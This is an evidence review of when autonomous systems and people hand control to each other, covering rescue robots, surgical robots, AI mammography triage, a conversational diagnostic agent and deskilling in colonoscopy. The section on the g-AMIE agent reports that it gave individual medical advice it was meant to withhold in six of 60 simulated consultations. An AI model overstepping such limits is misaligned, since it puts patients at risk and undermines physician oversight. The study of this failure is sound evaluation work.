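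None of these experiments timed how long people took to regain control after a robot's alarm, but earlier driving research timed how long drivers took to resume control of a car. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. At its top speed of 0.4 metres a second, the Birmingham robot could travel less than a metre in the shorter time and more than ten metres in the longer one. A remote operator may also have only a camera picture and a map, whereas a driver can see the road.

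The first command also doesn't show that the person has understood the situation. A driver may grab the wheel quickly and steer the wrong way, just as the novices in the tunnel experiment acted early and chose poor waypoints. A useful test would therefore record the time to the first command, the time until the machine is stable, and the mistakes made in between.

In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) measured both awareness and "handoff latency". However, the handoffs appear to be between people, since a person controlled each robot throughout. Eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear power station. In each pair, one person flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot that could close a valve and carry a dummy to safety.

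| Arrangement | Handoff latency | Awareness questions right | Collisions per trial | Workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 6.6 s | 91.1% | 0.9 | 38.2 |
| Separate places, shared display | 11.8 s | 80.0% | 3.0 | 57.7 |
| Same room, separate displays | 17.3 s | 69.3% | 3.3 | 42.0 |

Pairs who could see both robots' cameras handed over faster and hit fewer things than pairs who shared a room but each saw only their own robot's camera. They also needed fewer words, 158 per trial compared with 299. Being in the same room significantly reduced the pairs' workload, but sharing a display did not.

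The study had only 16 participants, none of them experts. But if the result holds for rescue teams, someone who may have to take over a robot should see its camera feed before the handover, and preferably sit beside the person controlling it.

### Displays and touch

Better displays could help people rebuild their awareness faster. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) compared augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the wearer's view, with a phone that showed the same information on a map. Thirty people followed a four-legged robot's directions around a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The researchers paused the task three times, blanked the display and asked participants about the robot and the surroundings. Just before these pauses, participants had encountered a remote-controlled car, a table they would have to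 duck under and a person walking by.

The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with seven of the 15 with phones. But the glasses did not significantly improve people's ability to understand what the robot was doing, predict what it would do next or notice hazards in the room. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with glasses spent the time they saved on the map looking largely at the floating graphics instead of the room.

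This is a warning for designers of takeover displays, because an operator needs all three levels of awareness. A red marker above the robot shows where it is but not why it has stopped. However, the participants did not have to control the robot, so the experiment does not show whether the glasses would make a takeover faster or safer.

A design that shows who is in control, and also lets the operator feel it, comes from the German Aerospace Center. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, describe a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. The operator moves a second arm on the ground and feels forces through it. When the vision system is confident, it adds forces that guide the operator towards the target. If α is the human share of the command, as in the façade robot's controller, the rule is:

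- α = ½ when the vision system's uncertainty is at or below a threshold
- α = 1 when its uncertainty is above the threshold

The guiding force disappears when the uncertainty is too high, and the operator continues alone. A headset shows the current share of control and the system's confidence, and the operator can also change the share with a foot pedal.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of teleoperation used the arm to grasp an industrial valve that they could not see directly. With ordinary video, 13 succeeded, in an average of 160 seconds. With the headset and force feedback but no guidance, 14 succeeded, in an average of 149 seconds, too small a difference to conclude much about the displays. With guidance as well, all 15 succeeded and the average time fell to 62 seconds.

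Lee and colleagues then made the vision system fail. All 15 people still succeeded when the system switched off its guidance because its uncertainty was high, but only six succeeded with a version that kept guiding them wrongly. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a machine can detect its own failure and hand over successfully.

The test favoured the system in two ways. The researchers caused the failure with the same kind of artificial noise that they had used to evaluate the uncertainty estimate, so a natural failure might be harder to detect. The operators also had their hands on the controls throughout and already knew what they were trying to grasp, so they did not have to return from another task. A comparison with people who could switch off bad guidance with the pedal, but had no automatic trigger, would show how much the trigger adds.

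Assistance that takes control away from people caused more problems. *Affective Shared Autonomy* divided 30 people into three groups of ten. The first group controlled two robot arms entirely by hand. In the second, software took over an arm according to fixed rules about the task. In the third, the software took over when a program that analysed the operator's face, pulse and movements detected a negative state, such as stress or frustration, for a full second.

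Pop-up messages announced the assistance, but people in the fixed-rule group overlooked them because they were concentrating on the camera picture. Some then had minor conflicts with the arm when it started to move by itself. The handles moved too, so people could feel that something had changed, but only once the movement had begun, which left them no time to prepare.

The group with emotional triggers reported being focused or happy most often, at 79.2% of the recorded moments compared with 56.7% for manual control. But it completed the smallest share of the most difficult task, 40%, compared with 53% for manual control and 57% for the fixed rules. The program identified the operator's state correctly only 25.9% of the time. Since people were focused for most of the task, a program that labeled every moment "focused" would probably have been right more often. Because the trigger was so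 inaccurate, any benefit may have come from receiving occasional help and not from its timing.

The conflicts in this experiment resemble those in Birmingham, where the software also took control from someone who was using it. The robot dog and the suspended arm gave control to the person, and no such conflicts were reported in either experiment. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but taking control from a person may require a stronger reason and a clearer warning than handing it over.

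### Autonomous surgical robots

In surgery, the person who takes over may have to correct a needle or a cut already in progress. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University used a robot called STAR to join sections of pig intestine through keyhole surgery. The operator chose among plans the robot generated, and the researchers counted corrections to needle placement as one measure of how well the robot worked.

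In 2025, a newer Johns Hopkins system called SRT-H completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body, all without human intervention. Eight operations can't rule out a fairly frequent need for help. The 95% confidence interval for the share of operations that need a person runs from zero to about 37%.

Organs on a bench also don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment didn't measure how quickly a surgeon could recognise a bad cut, stop the robot and repair the damage.

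## Field trials in search and rescue

Field trials expose robots to problems that are mostly absent from laboratories, such as steep ramps, loose fencing and weak radio signals. The most direct comparison of rescue robots with and without human direction grew out of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest held by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, underground buildings and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly if it also reported the object's position to within 5 metres.

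At the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in Kentucky in September 2021, DARPA hid 40 objects and allowed each team only 45 reports. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so the Australian team CSIRO Data61 had its operators check every detection before submitting it. The team tied for the highest score but lost the tie-break, which depended on the time of the last find. Team CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

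Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used the Australian team's robots to find out how much the operator contributed. They began with records of four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. The team had found 16 of 44 objects, and its operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mainly to send them to unexplored areas. Those interventions led to two extra finds. Because the operators had intervened so little, the researchers suspected that the robots might manage without them.

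### Twelve missions with and without direction

The controlled experiment took place over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Staff rearranged fences and barrels each day to make a new course with 16 objects. On each course, two operators each ran two 30-minute missions, first with the ability to direct the robots and then without it. Most missions used three robots, a mix of tracked vehicles and four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics.

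In the directed missions, operators could drive a robot by hand, place waypoints, or mark areas for the robots to search first. Operators drove by hand for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time, the robots drove themselves, following tasks or priorities the operator had set. In the autonomous missions, the operator brought the robots to the start and then could only confirm or reject the objects the robots detected.

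| Six missions of each kind | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to reporting | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
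| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The total of 81 seems to include two objects that the operator reported after time ran out. The individual mission results add up to 79 and show where the difference came from.

| Objects found, out of 16 | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
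| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

One pair of missions accounts for 7 of the 11 extra finds. An obstacle had narrowed a passage on the second course, and the autonomous robots failed to explore much of the area beyond it. One robot got through, but the software then gave it no task farther in. The operator thought driving the robot briefly by hand or setting a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the other missions, the directed teams found 76 of 80 objects and the autonomous teams found 72.

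Six pairs are too few to settle how much direction helps. Three were ties, and the other three all favoured direction, which would happen by chance about one time in eight if neither method had an advantage. On the second course, the same software found seven objects in one autonomous mission and 14 in the other, so luck mattered a great deal.

Still, the blocked passage shows how a little well-timed help could make a big difference. The robots in this experiment did not request help. One operator said the only way to know about a motor fault was to notice that a robot had not moved, and wanted an alert system. If robots reported when they were stuck or had run out of useful tasks, operators might get much of the benefit of directing them without watching them all the time.

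### Faster finds but slower reports

The directed robots made their first detection 38 seconds sooner on average, but a detection is useful only once a person acts on it. In the first mission, which was directed, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after only 43 seconds. The operator did not look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and reported the find at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the autonomous mission that followed, the robots took 4 minutes 19 seconds to detect the same mannequin, but the operator reported it at 7 minutes 44 seconds, about six minutes earlier than before.

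Steering robots probably caused some of this delay. One operator told Robinson and colleagues that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". Both operators rated the directed missions as significantly more demanding. A rescue team could give the two jobs to different people, but the experiment did not test this.

The order of the missions may also explain part of the difference. Each operator did the autonomous mission second, on the same course with the objects in the same places, so they could recognise the objects more quickly. The operators were also not trying to report as fast as possible, because the score depended on the number of objects found.

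### What the autonomous missions left to people

In the autonomous missions, a person still made every identification. The detectors had to work in unfamiliar surroundings, so the team set them to miss fewer real objects, which meant accepting many false alarms. The experiment therefore measures how much steering the robots helps when a person already checks what they find, and it cannot show how the robots would have done with no human help.

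In directed missions, operators could also correct an object's label or position, but in autonomous missions they could only accept or reject the robot's version. One operator credited at least one find in the first mission to such a correction. Some of the directed teams' advantage may therefore have come from better identification rather than from steering.

Robinson and colleagues do not report how many false detections the operators rejected, so readers cannot calculate the deferral rate or the share of deferrals that were unnecessary.

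In both conditions, safety staff also followed each robot and could press an emergency stop if it was about to hurt someone or damage itself or a building. One operator admitted paying little attention to safety because the staff were there. A rescue team could not have staff follow every robot into a collapsed building.

There were too few safety events to favour either method. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with direction and one per 371 minutes without it. They describe this as a 34% reduction, but it rests on two events compared with three, the most even split possible for five events. With direction, one robot fell into a ditch, and staff stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. Without direction, one robot caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled on temporary fencing. The count excludes a robot that entered an area the organisers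 had meant to close off.

Human control can cause damage. One operator recalled that operators on an earlier cave run took over from robots they did not trust and made them roll over. Another said a bad mood might have led to more interventions that day.

Each of the two operators had taken part in about 100 runs, so the results may not apply to an ordinary rescue crew. In the tunnel simulation by Jiang and colleagues, which used the same robot software, novices' waypoints brought no clear gain. The Brisbane operators also learned from watching the autonomous missions and said they would intervene less in future. This could have reduced the difference between their later directed missions and the autonomous ones.

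The course may have made both methods look better than they are. Even the autonomous teams found more than 80% of the objects in Brisbane, whereas the same team had found 36% in the Queensland caves. The software had improved by then, but the caves were probably also much harder.

### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

The Brisbane result reflects the autonomy available in 2022. More recent evidence comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots look for casualties and assess their injuries so that medics can treat the most urgent first. The casualties are actors and mannequins with simulated injuries, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026).

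Teams' results at the 2025 event varied greatly between its two courses, an attack on a transport plane and a night ambush, so a good result on one was a poor guide to the other. The top team, DART, scored 536 points on one course and 192 on the other, while UAS-DTU scored 109 and 278. DARPA subtracted points for wrong reports, so some of these differences may reflect false alarms as well as missed injuries.

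The final took place in Texas in November 2026. In its first test, robots had 15 minutes to locate casualties autonomously, and each false alarm lowered the score. This was harder than the autonomous missions in Brisbane, where a person filtered out false alarms. Teams that passed the autonomous tests could compete for the main prize in a second stage, working alongside medics.

Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's team RoboScout won the challenge with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. The scenario was a tornado that had hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements.

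This is good evidence that autonomous search has improved, but weak evidence about when robots should hand over control. The scores compare teams with each other, not with medics working alone. DARPA also gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose machines spent at least 60% of the scenario in autonomous mode. Treating severely injured casualties made up 20% of the score. If the score without the bonus was out of 100, a team that lost the bonus by using more human control would have had to treat an extra 75% of those casualties to make up the points on that measure alone. Better control could also have earned points elsewhere, but the rule discouraged handovers that might have been useful.

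A confidence threshold cannot prevent every missed casualty, because the robot has no sighting to pass on if its detector does not register a half-buried person at all.

Language models could also change the operator's job by turning a spoken or written goal into a plan for several robots. Evidence for this in rescue work is still limited. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) tested a planner for drones in a simulator. *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2025) reports field tests, but on farm work such as taking thermal images of pistachio trees. Another farm planner, *One For All* (2025), returns an error message instead of a plan when an instruction is too ambiguous. This is a sensible way to defer if the user can rephrase the instruction, but a robot deep underground may be unable to contact the user.

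*HEROIC* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the search for a victim while a faster layer of software steers the robot. The model takes seconds to minutes to make each decision and cannot move the robot while the faster layer is steering, so the two do not compete for control the way people and software did in the Birmingham experiment. The ground robot abandons a possible victim if it cannot verify the sighting within 75 seconds of arriving. A deferral policy could send those sightings to a person instead, because a wrong rejection might leave someone behind.

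### The Monviso search

AI has also helped rescuers search drone photographs for a missing climber. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, went missing in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, data from Ivaldo's phone narrowed the search to 183 hectares of the north face. In July 2025, drones took 2,600 photographs there in five hours, and software analysed them in an afternoon.

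India TV (2026) reports that the software flagged dozens of possible anomalies, some of which needed expert assessment. This narrowed thousands of photographs to a manageable number for people to check. One anomaly was a red object, which rescuers sent a drone back to inspect. They recognised Ivaldo's helmet and recovered the body.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026) describes the role of AI as critical. AI certainly saved time, since a person spending 20 seconds on each of the 2,600 photographs would need more than 14 hours to check them all. But the melted snow, the phone data and the drones' access to dangerous ground also helped, and a person might have spotted the red helmet in the same photographs.

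This success shows that the method can work, but not how often. One success in one search gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%. Even this range is probably too favourable, because searches in which the software flags only rocks and litter rarely make the news.

A count of false alarms would show how much work the software creates. If it flagged 40 objects and a drone needed ten minutes to inspect each, the inspections would take almost seven hours. That delay is acceptable when recovering a body after ten months but could be far too slow for an injured climber.

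The number of missed people matters even more, because rescuers use an empty search to decide where to look next. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a missing person is in the photographed area. If the software and its human checkers would find that person 80% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23%

If they would find the person only 40% of the time, the chance that the person is in the searched area is still 47%, and moving the search elsewhere could be a serious mistake. Rescue teams could measure the detection rate by placing mannequins or clothing at known points before a practice flight, then counting how many the software flags and how many of those the human checkers recognise.

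### When the radio link fails

A robot that loses its radio link cannot hand over control, even if it recognises that it needs help. The Brisbane missions mostly avoided this problem because staff had placed radio relays around the course in advance. In the competition, robots could drop relays as they went, but an operator had to order each drop.

The robots could also explore alone beyond radio range, then drive back towards the base until they had exchanged all their data. Robots that met could share maps and findings, so one could carry another's data back. This is a delayed form of deferral, since a photograph of a possible survivor may take many minutes to reach a person.

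A deferral policy has to account for the time a robot spends returning to radio range. Suppose a robot is 150 metres beyond range and travels at half a metre a second. It needs five minutes to regain the signal and five more to get back to where it was searching, which is a third of a 30-minute mission, not counting the wait for an answer. Under the optimal deferral rule, this delay means the robot should settle more minor questions itself, such as which of two corridors to explore first. If it finds a likely survivor, it should normally carry that information back at once or pass it to another robot that can, because the information may matter more than the rest of the search.

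Some actions should remain forbidden however long the operator takes to answer. A robot might be allowed to map open corridors alone but not to push through rubble that could be resting on a casualty. The team needs to set these limits before the mission, because it cannot add them after the link has failed.

The robot also has to detect a lost connection quickly. Commonly, the base sends a regular signal, and the robot stops obeying its last driving command if the signal is absent for a set time. A robot moving at 1 metre a second with a two-second limit would travel 2 metres before reacting. A shorter limit reduces that distance but causes more unnecessary stops when the signal drops out briefly.

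The right fallback state depends on the machine. A ground robot can usually stop, although it should first back out of a passage that rescuers or other robots need. A hovering drone uses up its battery, so it must turn back while it has enough charge to reach a safe landing place. If the route back is dangerous, it may be better to wait for another robot to restore the link.

When the connection returns, the robot should discard old driving commands, because the operator sent them for a situation that may no longer exist. It should then show the operator where it is and what it did while out of contact. The robot's software should stay in control until the operator explicitly accepts the handover.

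The operator also needs a plan for losing contact with a robot. If the robot has not returned by an agreed time, the team should treat it as lost and decide whether to send another. After a Spot robot fell in Brisbane, one operator concluded that a second robot should always follow it. Robinson and colleagues did not deliberately cut the radio link, so their missions cannot show which of these rules works best. A future trial could cut the link at random moments, then compare how many casualties each rule finds and how long reports take to reach a rescuer.

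## Clinical trials and cohort studies

In clinical trials and cohort studies, unlike in replays of old scans, working clinicians respond to the AI system and researchers follow the patients until they know who was ill. Researchers running a randomised trial randomly assign which patients the system handles, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result. Cohort studies don't assign patients randomly, so researchers have to correct for differences between the groups.

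Breast screening has produced very large studies of both kinds.

### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or the usual two read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which were found between screenings.

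Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam scoring below 10, and two read each exam scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score while they read, and for scores of 8 or more they switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They also had instructions to recall for further tests any woman in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 342 exams that the AI failed to analyse went through standard double reading.

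| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This result is the strongest evidence so far that a risk score can help a clinic use its specialists better.

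A radiologist still read every scan in the study, so it is not evidence that the AI could decide alone. The AI put 655 exams in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women for more tests. Recalling all of them automatically would have increased the total number of women recalled by about 400, or more than a third. Hernström and colleagues use this result to argue that radiologists should keep the final decision.

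The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the allocation of readers. Removing the second radiologist from more than 90% of exams would, by itself, probably cause a few cancers to be missed. The extra detections more likely came from the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk exams and look harder at high-risk ones. A third group with the same allocation but no visible scores or marks would have separated these effects.

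### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Interval cancers are a better test of safety than the number of cancers found, because they include tumours that the screening missed. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim. That interval is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result does not establish the 12% reduction that the news site ecancer attributed to the AI.

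The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, 11 fewer than the roughly 93 in the other group, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening without AI. Some may be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, and others might never have harmed the woman.

The types of cancer partly support both explanations. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of least aggressive non-invasive cancers did not increase. But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If early detection explains most of the gain, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

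These extra cancers also raise sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

All the scans came from one make of machine, and 16 radiologists read them with one AI product. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. The radiologists may have learned to use the AI better, but chance could also explain the change.

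### Safety-net alerts in Germany

The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites and used a version of the decision-referral method from the earlier German replay. As in Sweden, people read every exam, while the AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and issued "safety net" alerts for the most suspicious ones.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports what happened to the alerts among the 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the AI:

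- 3,959 exams scored high enough for an alert.
- Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of them, having judged the exam unsuspicious.
- They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156.
- The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists found one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, which seems a good use of their time. The researchers state that all 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This is probably an overestimate, because a second radiologist also read each exam and might have flagged some of them.

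The rejected alerts are a bigger uncertainty. Leibig and colleagues assumed in their replay that radiologists would accept every warning, but in practice they rejected just over half. Only follow-up can show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. If cancer was even a quarter as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, radiologists dismissed about 55 cancers the AI had flagged.

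The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less careful. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those in the comparison group, who read without the AI software, found 25 among 107,164 such exams, or 2.3 per 10,000. If the tags did make radiologists less careful, they missed about 16 cancers as a result, far fewer than the alerts helped them find. The difference in rates is only borderline statistically significant, and these raw counts don't adjust for which radiologists chose to use the AI.

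The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. The AI group's advantage in cancers found would have shrunk slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group. This calculation is the closest the study comes to testing machine-only decisions, which the clinics did not try. It counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed. Skipping the exams tagged as normal would save about 46% of reading time in the AI group, less than their 59% share of its exams, because radiologists already read them faster, in an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others.

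### When radiologists choose which cases the AI sees

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided exam by exam whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before deciding. Some read the exams tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because case conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program.

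This habit can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 exams, six of which show cancer, and the AI correctly tags 600 as normal. If the radiologist reads those 600 with the AI and the other 400 without it, the AI group has no cancers and the comparison group has 15 per 1,000. The AI would appear to make the radiologist miss every cancer, even though it had made no difference.

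The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely radiologists were to use the AI on each exam, based on who read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to exams where radiologists were about as likely to use the AI as not.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
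| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The claim that the AI found more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends heavily on the statistical model. To check the model, the researchers repeated the analysis with a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The difference in cancers found was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the bias could be more than half as large as the reported benefit.

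The Swedish result makes it more likely that the benefit is real, because the AI still increased the number of cancers found when random assignment prevented this kind of selection. PRAIM adds variety, with 119 radiologists and five makes of scanner. Neither study shows how a radiologist would perform on a day made up only of cases an AI could not settle.

### Simulated consultations with g-AMIE

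A conversational agent has to withhold medical advice throughout the conversation, because a patient may ask for a diagnosis at any point. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician.

g-AMIE first asks about symptoms and medical history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to choose among them, and summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it. Before each message goes out, a second program checks it for advice and can rewrite it up to three times. After the conversation, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

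The study tests whether the system can keep to its limits and whether the physician's review improves the result. It does not test whether the system can recognise a difficult case, because every case goes to a physician, as in the first stage of the Utah prescription pilot.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to avoid giving advice. The reviewing physicians did not know who or what had held each conversation.

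| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, often after edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Experts rated the overall result favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The system gave advice it was supposed to withhold in six of the 60 consultations, even though a separate program checked every message. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants gave such advice about as often, but a hospital would want a lower failure rate for a rule meant to protect patients.

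When physicians reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses, their edits improved the quality in four scenarios and reduced it in 13. The theory of deferral predicts this when the person is less accurate than the machine on the cases they receive. However, physicians also removed invented details and added advice to seek more urgent care, and such changes could matter more than the order of a list of diagnoses.

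The comparison with human clinicians is less informative because they worked by text under a rule that most physicians never follow. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. Reviewing a g-AMIE case reportedly took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, but this reduction is also uncertain because the consultation times came from an earlier study.

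### Real patients

Google has since tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google Research describes this as a feasibility study, meaning it was mainly meant to find out whether the system could work in a clinic at all. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment while a person monitored the conversation and could interrupt it.

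According to the medical news service ReachMD, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the physicians'. The physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

These results are encouraging, but they do not confirm the simulation's findings. AMIE gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, which g-AMIE was forbidden to do. Patients may have brought up those suggestions at the appointment and influenced the final diagnosis. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without the AI.

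A hundred patients are too few to measure rare harm. Even if none of the conversations had caused harm, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm would extend to about 3.6%. The result also applies only to a system that a person watches live, and live supervision removes much of the saving that g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to provide.

A randomised study could supply the missing comparison, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one. It also explains that the Boston study judged safety partly by how often the supervisor had to interrupt. This measure is reasonable, but it depends on the supervisor noticing problems.

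### Colonoscopy without the AI

All these systems rely on clinicians keeping their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regular use of AI could make doctors worse at colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. The study covered four Polish clinics that began using polyp-highlighting software in late 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others.

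The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

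Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less attentive without it. But several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

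The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture. One sign of this is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later procedures with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been high by chance.

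Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises similar concerns about the patients and the missing withdrawal times, and adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to procedures without AI. A comparison group of clinics that never received the software would have shown whether detection fell there too.

### Later studies of skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

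| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but almost none of that gain remained after the AI was removed, once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

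This is good evidence against a large, general loss, but it does not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

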